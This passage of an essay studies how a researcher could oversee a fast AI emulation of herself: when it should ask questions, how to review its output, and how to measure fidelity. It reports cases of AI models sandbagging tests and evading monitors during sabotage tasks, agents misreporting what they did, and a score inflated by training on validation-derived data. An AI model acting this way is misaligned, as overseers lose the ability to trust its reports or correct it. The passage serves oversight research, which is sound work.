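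Under the same design, an emulation would hold its questions until one was serious enough to justify interrupting the researcher, then ask related ones while she had the problem in mind. It would predict each answer before she gave it, and the session would end once its predictions were good enough. But the robot could pause with the cloth on the table, whereas an emulation that waits for her loses 50 emulated hours for every hour of delay. If it keeps working instead, it may build on a decision she is about to reject.

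### Which questions to ask

The emulation learns much more from some questions than from others. Suppose it needs to know how often a supervision scheme may fail before the researcher gives up on it. It can ask about a failure rate of 50%, then about 25% or 75% depending on her answer, and keep halving the range. Seven questions are enough to find her limit to within one percentage point. If it learned only from cases that happened to come up, it would need about a hundred cases. Using earlier answers to choose the next question is called *active learning*.

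Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, worked out what it can save an imitator. Suppose the imitator may lose at most *r* steps' worth of reward over a run of T steps. Because errors compound, its error rate per step has to be below about *r*/T². Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to one over the error rate, and the expert may have to carry out up to T steps to provide each independent example. That makes about T³/*r* labelled steps. Active learning reduces the number to about

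T × log(T³/*r*)

For 100 steps and an allowed loss of 0.1, the totals are 10 million and about 1,600. These figures omit constants and come from guarantees, so practical savings are likely to be smaller. The calculation also assumes that one of the available models matches the expert exactly and that the program can simulate the task any number of times without the expert.

Judah and colleagues' practical version saved fewer questions, but still many. In a simulation where a moving cart has to balance a pole, it performed perfectly after 30 to 35 questions. A program that asked what to do at each step along the expert's path needed 100 questions to come close.

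To pick a question, their program trained five models on different samples of the answers so far, then looked for situations it was likely to reach and where the models' predictions differed. A version that looked only at disagreement asked about cases where the pole had already fallen and no answer could help. An emulation could make a similar mistake by asking the researcher subtle questions about attacks that her project will never consider. A good question is one where her answer is hard to predict and a lot of later work depends on it.

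*Guardian Angels* includes a prompt that partly does this. It has a language model read an essay or interview, think of many questions for the subject, write several possible answers to each, and only then choose the most interesting question. Branwen reports that the models converge on questions whose answers vary widely, and that he often needs a break after answering one. But he judged the questions himself, and an emulation would also have to notice during a long task that a question is needed, which an interviewer doesn't have to do.

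### Asking when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a more cautious rule, with proofs about how often the imitator asks and what happens when it doesn't. The rule is meant for settings that never restart, whereas most theory assumes that the program can practise the same task repeatedly from the beginning. A salesperson who offends a client, for example, can't start the relationship afresh. The researcher can restore an earlier draft, so she needs this protection mainly for steps she can't undo.

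Their imitator starts with a large collection of models of the person, each with a weight that reflects how plausible it is. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights from the choices the person has made, and ignores its own. A model that gave the person's choices a high probability gains weight.
2. It ranks the models by weight, and keeps a model only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
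3. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the emulation has to pick one of three definitions, A, B or C, and keeps three equally plausible models of the researcher:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
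| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Lowest | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The bottom row adds up to 50%, so the emulation asks her half the time. If it asks and she chooses B, the weights of the three models change from a third each to about 17%, 25% and 58%. If α is 0.2, Model 1 falls below the cutoff and drops out. The lowest probabilities among the other two models are 20%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 60%, so if the same choice came up again, the chance of asking would be 40%.

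The rule makes the emulation very cautious. If even one of the kept models predicts that she would never take an action, the emulation will never take it without consulting her. Averaging the models would be less safe, because the others could outweigh the one that rules the action out.

Cohen and colleagues try the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" to each choice with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 probabilities with three possible values each, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if there is good evidence that the recommendations don't follow the client's probabilities.

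Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. That is one question every 67 steps, but on most steps clients request nothing. By the stated probabilities, clients make about 12,300 requests per run, so the imitator asked the agent about roughly 4% of them.

This is a very easy setting because the same three clients keep coming back with the same tastes, twelve numbers describe the agent completely, and her true model is in the collection from the start. The result shows that the rule can work, but we can't use it to predict how many questions a researcher would get.

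The theorem about the number of questions is more general. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then on average

Σ θ³ ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

where the sum runs over all steps for ever, |A| is the number of possible actions, and *w* is the weight that the true model of the person has at the start. Because the total is finite, the imitator can't go on asking at a constant rate for ever.

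But the theorem limits the sum of the *cubes* of the probabilities, which is much weaker than a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the probability of asking at step *t* is 1/√t. The cubes add up to at most about 2.6, however long the imitator runs. The expected number of questions is the sum of the probabilities themselves, which is about 400 over the first 40,000 steps and 4,000 over the first 4 million, and keeps growing. So the theorem allows an unlimited number of questions, as long as they become rarer.

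The limit is also far too loose to use for planning. In the restaurant example, there are 17 possible actions and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but over 32,768 steps the sum couldn't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked every time.

A larger α lowers the limit on questions but weakens the guarantee that the true model is kept. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the kept ones throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*, so α should be far smaller than *w*. But each halving of α multiplies the limit on questions by eight. They also prove that, as long as the true model is kept, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge.

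### Will the questions dwindle?

*Guardian Angels* predicts a similar decline for personal emulations, from frequent questions at first toward "a few hard, informative questions per day", as long as the emulation's output stays constant. Branwen reasons, citing DAgger in support, that the emulation can train on the right answer each time it asks, so it needn't make that mistake again. He doesn't want the questions to stop altogether, because he wouldn't trust an emulation that never asks.

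For the researcher, "a few" would be a very small share of the decisions. The emulation makes 8,000 decisions over 400 emulated hours in one of her eight-hour days. Five questions a day would be one for every 1,600 decisions, or one every 80 emulated hours. Branwen also mentions autonomy of more than 99%, which is much less demanding. An emulation that made exactly 99% of its decisions alone would still send her 80 questions a day.

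The decline is plausible for routine matters, since the emulation should soon learn how she likes proofs laid out and which authors she distrusts. The theory gives less reason to expect a decline for the conceptual decisions that make her worth copying.

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues requires the true model of the person to be in the collection. They say this is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. If the true model is missing, the imitator can settle on the closest wrong one as the others lose weight and drop out. With no disagreement left between models, the imitator stops asking questions but keeps making errors, which would look the same to the researcher as success.

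DAgger doesn't need a perfect model, but its guarantee depends on how well the best available model performs. If that model still gets 1% of decisions wrong in the situations it reaches, Branwen's emulation will make about 400 errors in her working week, however many questions she has answered. Her hope that the emulation will never repeat a mistake also depends on the training generalising properly from her answers, which a later section covers.

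New problems are the other difficulty. Branwen describes working through a finite number of bugs, but research is supposed to produce questions that nobody has met before. If 0.5% of the emulation's decisions were of a new kind, she would get 40 questions a day indefinitely, even if one answer settled each kind for good. For her to get only five a day, new kinds would have to make up no more than about 0.06% of decisions.

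The restaurant example shows the same thing. The imitator asked about 162 questions per client, and its questions became rare because no new clients arrived. If a new client had come every day and required as many questions, the agent would have answered about 160 a day for as long as she stayed in business.

Speed makes this worse. If the emulation ran at 100 times her speed instead of 50, it would reach new problems twice as fast and ask twice as many questions per day. Branwen's condition of constant output excludes this case, but the main attraction of a fast emulation is that it can do much more work than the person could. So a researcher who moves on to new problems should probably expect the number of questions to fall during each stretch of familiar work and rise again when the subject changes, and she should be suspicious if it doesn't rise then.

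### The errors it doesn't ask about

All the rules that depend on doubt share a weakness, because the emulation asks only about decisions it doubts. In the cloth-folding trial, both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask, even though its action was far from what the person would have done. Judah and colleagues saw a more lasting failure when they tested an existing program that asked for help whenever its confidence fell below an automatically chosen threshold. On the pole-balancing task, it learned quickly, became confident and stopped asking before it could do the job well. They tried several ways of adjusting the threshold, and none worked reliably across their four tasks.

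Better *calibration* would help. An emulation is well calibrated if, among the decisions where it gives a 90% chance that the researcher would agree, she does agree with 90%. But even a perfectly calibrated emulation that decides alone whenever it is at least 99.9% sure will get up to one in a thousand of those decisions wrong, which could be 40 errors in her working week.

In practice, catching more errors means raising more false alarms. Suppose that 2% of the emulation's 40,000 weekly decisions are wrong, and that it asks about 90% of the wrong ones and only 1% of the right ones, which would be impressive. She would get 1,112 questions a week, 392 of them unnecessary, and the emulation would still make 80 errors without asking her. Raising the threshold for asking would reduce the questions but let more errors through.

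Branwen is fairly hopeful about language models here. He says that larger ones are better calibrated and that ensembles give the best available estimates of a network's uncertainty, though most of the studies he cites on ensembles date from 2016 to 2021, before chatbots. He also complains that most chatbots are incurious about their users and don't ask questions, partly because they don't know how to ask useful ones. If he is right on both counts, being able to estimate uncertainty hasn't yet led most chatbots to ask questions.

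A model may also be well calibrated about facts but not about one person. It might assign a 95% probability to a theorem being true, yet be unable to predict whether the researcher would consider the theorem relevant. The builder would have to measure the model's calibration on the researcher's own decisions, and good calibration on old problems might not hold on new ones.

An emulation that has drifted back to reasoning like an ordinary assistant may also judge its own decisions as an assistant would, and see no reason to ask her about them. A partial remedy is to give each important decision to a fresh copy of the emulation, which has her archive but hasn't been through the long project, and to ask her when the two copies disagree. The fresh copy should get a neutral description of the problem, since models that read a drifted agent's record tended to drift too. Comparing the copies wouldn't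 catch mistakes that come from the archive, because both would make them.

Even an outside check on drift may be no better than a fixed schedule for deciding when to ask. In the role-play experiment by Leins and colleagues, corrections triggered by the judges' ratings showed no clear advantage over corrections at fixed times.

The researcher therefore still needs random reviews, and she should draw them from the decisions the emulation did not ask about. The questions it sends her are a poor guide to its overall accuracy, since it picked them for being doubtful. In the illustration above, about 0.2% of the unasked decisions are wrong, and a random sample of 60 would contain at least one error only 12% of the time. If the emulation became overconfident and stopped asking altogether, the error rate would rise to 2%, and a sample of 60 would contain at least one error about 70% of the time.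 Adding a second week's sample would raise that chance to 91%.

She can also use these samples to work out why the emulation is asking fewer questions. It may have learned her views, or it may have become more confident without becoming more like her. If she keeps finding no errors in the samples, she can let it ask less. If she starts finding errors, she should make it ask more often, even if it reports no doubts.

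## What should the person be shown?

In a half-hour meeting, the researcher can read only a small part of what her emulation has written. Suppose it writes 100 tokens a second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so that is about 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. Brysbaert (*How many words do we read per minute?*, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. One copy of the emulation therefore writes about 19 times as fast as she can read.

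If they meet every 63 emulated hours, as in the earlier calculation, the emulation works for 76 minutes between meetings and writes about 340,000 words. She would need nearly 24 hours to read them all. In half an hour she could read about 7,100 words, or 2%, if she did nothing else. Since she also has to think about what she reads and correct it, she will see well under 2%, so it matters a lot who chooses that part and how.

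### What different material reveals

| Material | Drift it can reveal | Drift it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Final claims | A conclusion she would reject on sight | A bad argument for a conclusion she likes |
| A summary | A change of topic or direction | Anything the summary's writer didn't notice or mention |
| Decisions that could have gone another way | A definition or assumption she wouldn't have chosen | A choice that nobody recognised as a choice |
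| Random raw excerpts | A general change in standards or style of reasoning | One bad decision somewhere else |
| Points where repeated runs disagreed | A conclusion that depends on luck | A mistake that every run makes |

Final claims take the researcher the least time to review. After 63 emulated hours, the emulation might report that the supervision scheme withstands every attack it considered. The researcher may find that plausible without learning that the emulation stopped considering attacks in which the AI behaves well for months before attacking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

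A list of decisions would be more likely to expose that choice, especially if each entry gives the alternatives and the later work that depends on the decision. But at 20 decisions per emulated hour, the emulation makes 1,260 between meetings. Reviewing them at a minute each would take her 21 hours, so she can only see a selection.

Raw excerpts are much better for spotting an emulation's habits than for finding one particular mistake. If the person reads 600 words out of 340,000, the chance of seeing a given sentence is about 0.2%. But if the emulation has stopped looking for counterexamples to its own claims, almost any few pages of argument might show it.

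Repeated runs use computing time instead of her time. The builder can have five copies of the emulation do the same piece of work and show her where their conclusions differ. If there are two possible definitions and each copy independently picks the first 90% of the time, the five copies will disagree 41% of the time. If each picks the first 99% of the time, they will disagree only 5% of the time. If the emulation always picks the same definition, they will never disagree, even if she would reject that definition.

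### When the emulation summarises its own work

A summary written by the emulation can hide drift, even though it suits a busy person and the emulation knows the work best. An emulation that has drifted may not regard its new definition of a term as a departure, so it has no reason to mention it. It might write that it "clarified what counts as successful supervision", and believe it. The person would read a fluent account in her own style and see nothing wrong.

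People can easily accept an agent's mistaken account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of Magentic-UI, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its steps. One participant used it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The log recorded three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

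It would be safer to have a separate model write the summary from a record kept by ordinary software, which would include the files the emulation changed and the text it deleted. Every sentence of the summary should link to the passage it describes. The separate model also needs the researcher's original plan and definitions, because if it sees only work that has drifted from them, it may assume that work is what the researcher intended.

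### How well do people review an agent's work?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used it for several everyday tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

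The second study compared three ways of condensing the log. Participants judged whether a finished answer was correct, using one of these displays and, if they wanted, the full log:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
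| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The reasons people gave are probably more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A researcher reviewing her own emulation is especially likely to make this mistake, because its process is supposed to look like hers.

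For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist and the assumptions into the log, with links between them. Twelve new participants used both this version and the original, on different tasks. They judged correctly 77% of the time with the new version and 73% with the old, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. Participants who recognised a wrong answer did so slightly faster with the new version, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, because they reflected the agent's own claims, including the false ones. The researcher should therefore ask for the list of assumptions and leave out the check marks.

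*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people catch mistakes that nothing draws attention to. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each had a coding agent write six short functions. Two of the six contained a mistake that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

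Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the mistake, so this doesn't prove that participants would have caught the other mistakes by looking longer. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%. The researcher's expertise in her subject should help her, but the advanced programmers still missed more than 40% of the mistakes in code they could read in full.

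Some of the results suggest how to arrange a meeting. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out, although practice may explain part of the gain. They also fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a flawless task came in between. These samples are small, and overall participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one. If the effect is real, it fades quickly, and the researcher should look at the most important decisions just after she has seen the emulation get something wrong.

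These were short tasks with right answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most oversight experiments for using artificial checking tasks like these. Agents in everyday use also tend to stop for people much sooner than the emulation would. Among 86 deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Conceptual research has no answer key and far longer arguments, so the experiments probably overstate how well a person would review a day or a week of it. But the researcher only has to recognise a choice she wouldn't make, which may be easier than finding a bug.

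### Can another model pick out the decisions?

If she can't read the record, another AI model could act as a critic and point out the choices that most need her attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models do this for software. One of its tests uses 100 real coding sessions. In most of them, the user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting data the user wanted to keep. The critic reads the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision the user should check. Two AI judges score its answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with one that human reviewers have approved. The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

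The critic did worse on longer sessions. Averaged over three of the models, it cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. A typical session in the longest third had about 86,000 tokens, but the researcher's emulation would write about 450,000 between meetings.

Sun and colleagues improved these results with a program that sorts the record before the critic reads it. The program groups each request with the actions that followed and the agent's reply, and keeps a link to the original text. It uses no language model, so there is no risk of a model altering the account of what happened. In the longest sessions, sorting raised the share with correctly cited evidence from 42% to 53%. It improved the choice of decisions less, and one model got slightly worse.

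Another of their tests is closer to the researcher's problem. They changed a piece of software in five ways that contradicted its documentation but that its existing tests didn't detect. In one, a scoring program that had required an exact match began to accept answers with a similar meaning, much as an emulation might replace one definition of success with a looser one. With the sorted record, the best model scored 0.73 at explaining the changes, but the weakest scored less than 0.2. The critic could compare the code with its documentation, which is another reason to give the critic the researcher's own definitions.

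They also tried the method on five research tasks adapted from documented failures of automated research. In one, the agent had trained a model on data derived from the validation set, which inflated the score. In another, it had given a new method and the old one unequal search budgets. The coding agent Codex disclosed the problem to the user in all five cases when it used the review tools, and in none without them. Five selected cases can't show how often the method would work, but they include the kind of decision a researcher would want to know about.

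A critic of this quality can help fill her list of decisions, but she shouldn't let it choose the whole list. Changes to the files that hold her definitions and assumptions should go on the list automatically, however the critic rates their importance.

### Can she rely on its written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is an incomplete record of how the model reached a decision, and it may be getting less informative, even though it's the natural place for the researcher to look for the reason behind the decision.

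OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

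OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it judges Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The results show that such a model's written reasoning can leave out something important, but not that an emulation built on it would deceive the researcher.

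The trend may continue. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They weren't necessarily saying that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

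An emulation has learned to write as the person does, so it can produce the reasons she would have given for a decision it reached in some other way. If she reads its chain of thought, she should treat it as more of the emulation's writing and check it against what the emulation did next. For example, if the emulation writes that it considered slow attacks and found them harmless, the record should contain some work on slow attacks.

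### Answering before looking

*Blind elicitation* can avoid some of these problems. The researcher reads a short description of a decision, says what she would do and why, and only then finds out what the emulation did.

Blind elicitation guards against two well-known errors. *Anchoring* is the tendency for the first answer a person sees to pull their own answer toward it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence independently. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a long line of research on automation bias, in which people's reliance on automation varied with their trust, their workload and the system's reliability. They also describe *cognitive forcing*, a family of methods that make people think about a problem before or while they receive an AI's help. Blind elicitation is a strict form of cognitive forcing.

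As one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants pointed out, citations make the reader follow the path the agent took, so the reader can check that path but not the sources the agent never looked at. An emulation's answer could influence the researcher even more, because it comes with arguments that the researcher finds natural. There doesn't seem to be an experiment on people reviewing their own emulations, so we don't know how much blind answers would help.

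Blind questions, which the person answers before seeing the emulation's answer, also produce better evidence of fidelity. If she approves an answer she has already read, she may have agreed with it beforehand, or reading it may have persuaded her. If she gives the same answer blind, the emulation predicted her answer. A different answer doesn't prove that the emulation has drifted, since she might also answer differently on another day, but it gives her a specific place to check.

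The description mustn't give the answer away. For example, the question "Now that success means detecting 99% of attacks, which attacks should come first?" assumes a definition of success that she might reject. A separate model should write the description from the state of the project just before the decision and leave the question open. Multiple choice is quicker, but it can leave out the answer she would have given.

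Blind answers take longer. Suppose she needs one minute to approve an answer she can see and three minutes to work out her own. Three blind questions then take six extra minutes, or five emulated hours if the emulation is waiting, so she has time to treat only a few decisions this way at each meeting. If she answers two randomly drawn questions each time, she will need 30 meetings to give the 60 answers used in the earlier sampling bound.

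### Choosing a question worth asking

Random questions measure how well the emulation predicts her, but many of them will be dull. To find the most informative questions, the builder could adapt Branwen's "interview prompt" from *Guardian Angels*, mentioned earlier. He describes an early version in *10 Questions for Joseph Henrich*, a log of his attempts to find questions for a podcast interview with the anthropologist.

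In that version, a language model first summarises the subject's ideas, career, allies and critics. It then drafts ten questions that suit only this person, with three imagined answers to each question and a follow-up to each answer. Finally, it picks one question and explains the choice.

The imagined answers are meant to expose weak questions. If all three are similar, the model can predict the person's answer, so there is little reason to ask.

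The questions in the log also vary a lot in quality. Henrich trained as an aerospace engineer, and GPT-4.5's first attempt was a question any interviewer might ask, about how engineering had shaped his approach to studying culture. The final revision, by GPT-5.5 Pro, is harder to answer with a prepared story: "Which engineering habit helped you see cultural evolution, and which habit was poisonous?" The improvement may be due more to the newer model and the revision than to the prompt, which Branwen didn't compare with a simpler one.

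An emulation's questions also have to matter to its later work, so a simple way to rank them is to multiply the chance that the emulation has guessed her answer wrongly by the emulated hours of work that depend on it. Suppose the emulation considers these two questions:

| Question | Chance its best guess is wrong | Work that depends on the answer | Expected work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the report treat bribery of human supervisors as an attack? | 50% | 40 emulated hours | 20 emulated hours |
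| Does a scheme succeed if it detects an attack only after the damage? | 10% | 300 emulated hours | 30 emulated hours |

The emulation should ask the second question, even though it is much less sure about the first. Three minutes of the researcher's time take up 2.5 emulated hours, so either question would be worth asking if these estimates were right. The emulation should record its guesses before she answers, so that the question also works as a blind test.

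The emulation estimates its own chance of being wrong, and if it has drifted, it may imagine only answers that fit its new views. The interview prompt should therefore supply only some of the questions, and others should be drawn at random from decisions the emulation didn't think worth raising.

### A half-hour agenda

The following agenda combines these methods. It is a design based on the evidence above, and nobody appears to have tested it.

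| Minutes | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Answers three questions blind: two randomly drawn decisions and one from the interview prompt | Whether the emulation still predicts her |
| 9–11 | Compares her answers with the emulation's | Where they differ, and whether the reason matters |
| 11–18 | Goes through six decisions, each with the alternatives and the work that depends on it | Whether the emulation has committed itself to something she rejects |
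| 18–23 | Reads two random excerpts of about 300 words each and opens a source if something looks odd | Whether the underlying work meets her standards |
| 23–25 | Looks at one conclusion on which repeated runs disagreed | Whether an important result depends on luck |
| 25–27 | Reads the emulation's own summary and says what is missing | Whether she can trust its account of its work |
| 27–30 | Dictates corrections and marks the work to redo | Nothing, but the meeting is useless without it |

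The blind questions have to come first, because the other material might reveal the emulation's answers. The decisions come after the comparison because seeing a disagreement may make her more careful for a few minutes, as it may have done for the programmers. The summary comes near the end, when she knows enough about the work to notice what the emulation has left out. Reading it at the start would influence how she saw everything else.

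She would read about 1,900 words, including the excerpts, if each blind question took 150 words, each decision 80, the disagreement 100 and the summary 250. That would take eight minutes at Brysbaert's average reading speed, leaving 22 minutes to think and speak. The 1,900 words are about 0.6% of what the emulation wrote.

The weakest part is probably the list of decisions. Seven minutes for six decisions leaves just over a minute each, while the programmers who fixed a hidden mistake spent nearly 11 minutes on one short function. She may be able to recognise a definition she dislikes in a minute, but she can't check a long argument that quickly. If a decision bothers her, she should drop the rest of the agenda and spend the remaining time on it. She might also spend every fourth or fifth meeting going through one argument from beginning to end.

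She could test the agenda the way Dissanayake and colleagues tested their programmers. Before some meetings, a colleague would copy the emulation's work, replace a definition in the copy with one she would reject, and have the emulation continue from there for a few emulated hours. She would then review the copy without knowing whether it contained a planted change. If she caught only two of ten such changes, she would know that her approval meant little, and she could spend more of her half hour on the parts of the agenda that exposed those two.

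## Can the person tell drift from progress?

A colleague who plants a bad definition in the emulation's work knows whether the researcher should have objected, but real disagreements have no known correct answer to check against. After 400 emulated hours, the emulation has read papers she hasn't opened and derived results she has never seen. If it now rejects one of her assumptions, it may have drifted, or it may have learned something that would change her mind too. She may have been wrong from the start, or her answers may simply vary from week to week.

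She should check that last possibility first, because it determines how often even a perfect copy would disagree with her.

### How steady is the original?

People often fail to repeat their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used an AI to interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model picked the person's answer 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their answers only 81% of the time. Few of these attitudes should change in two weeks, so much of the other 19% is probably hesitation or carelessness.

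The researcher may be steadier than this about her own subject, or less steady, because the questions that matter most to her project are the ones she hasn't settled. Nobody seems to have measured how consistently a scientist makes research decisions. The nearest figure is for committees. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, as Kirgis and colleagues recount. Some of that disagreement comes from differences between reviewers, so one person judging the same paper twice would presumably be more consistent.

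### Measuring agreement against her own consistency

Suppose the researcher answers 100 questions about her field before seeing the emulation's answers, and the emulation agrees with her on 72 and disagrees on 28. Two weeks later she answers the same questions again and gives the same answer to 80 of them. A copy whose answers varied as much as hers would have disagreed with her about 20 times, so only about 8 of the 28 disagreements need another explanation.

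Park and colleagues report accuracy as a share of the person's own consistency, which here gives 72/80, or 90%. But an ordinary assistant that knows only the researcher's job and field might agree with her on 60 questions, which would score 75% by the same measure. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the assistant's score and the researcher's own consistency the emulation has closed, which here is 12 of 20 points, or 60%.

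Her own consistency isn't a strict upper limit, however. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI copies of people, argues that a copy can't be more faithful to a person than the person is. For single answers this isn't quite right. Suppose that on some yes-or-no question she gives her usual answer 90% of the time. Two of her answers will then match with a probability of

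0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

If a person gives her usual answer 90% of the time, an emulation that always gives that answer will match her 90% of the time. It would be more predictable than she is without being more like her. Brunet recommends comparing the whole range of answers a person might give in a situation with the range the copy might give, which avoids this problem. For the emulation, that means recording a probability for each possible answer and checking the probabilities against what she says.

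Small differences are also hard to measure. With 100 questions, a gap between 72% and 80% could easily be chance. To detect a gap of that size reliably, she would need to answer roughly 440 questions twice. At three minutes an answer, that would take 44 hours, more than her working week, though using the same questions for both comparisons should lower this somewhat. She would need far fewer questions to notice a large drop. If the emulation's agreement fell to 50%, 60 questions would probably be enough.

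### How good are copies of ordinary people?

Results for *digital twins* (language models given information about a particular person) depend a lot on the questions. An early test used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions each. The twins were 72% accurate on questions held back from them, or 88% as accurate as the people themselves were at matching their earlier answers when asked again.

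Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies with people from that dataset, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the answer scale. Random answers scored 0.629 on this measure, and the twins scored 0.748. A model given only the person's demographic details, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The twins did better at ranking people against one another, but the average correlation was still only about 0.20.

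Peng and colleagues explain how twins can rank people correctly but misjudge each person. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model predicts 3 for both. Their twins predict 3 and 5. These predictions put the two people in the right order, but each is one point off, just as the demographic model's were.

Park and colleagues have since revised their study, using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adding survey answers to the interviews. Before asking the model each question, they removed that question from the information it received. The last column of this table applies the calculation from the example above.

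| Information the model had | Answers matching the person's | Distance covered from demographics to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 47% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 65% |
| Interview and survey, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 77% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The fine-tuned model was a smaller one, Qwen3.5-27B, which had trained on participants' answers to this kind of question.

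The two teams got different results on whether a copy resembles its original more than it resembles a generic model. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to the person's. In the revised work by Park and colleagues, the simulation with an interview and a survey agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64% of the time. Better models are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Peng and colleagues got similarly modest results with newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro. Park's team had interviews, and their survey questions were closer to what their model had already read about each person. After the original data collection, three members of Park's team also founded a company that sells simulations of people.

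A research project is probably more like the new studies than the survey, because it keeps raising questions that the archive doesn't cover. But a researcher's archive contains far more of her reasoning than 500 survey answers do.

Neither team got rid of what they call hyper-rationality. Peng and colleagues' digital twins knew facts that the people they emulated didn't, and gave more textbook answers. Adding interviews and surveys did not improve Park and colleagues' predictions of people's choices in games played for real money. An emulation might likewise adopt a standard answer where the researcher would have followed a hunch.

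This suggests an easy way to check any disagreement: putting the same question to an ordinary assistant that knows nothing about the researcher. If the emulation's new views keep matching the assistant's as the project goes on, the emulation is probably turning back into an assistant. A single match proves little, since the assistant may be right.

### Would she recognise her own thinking?

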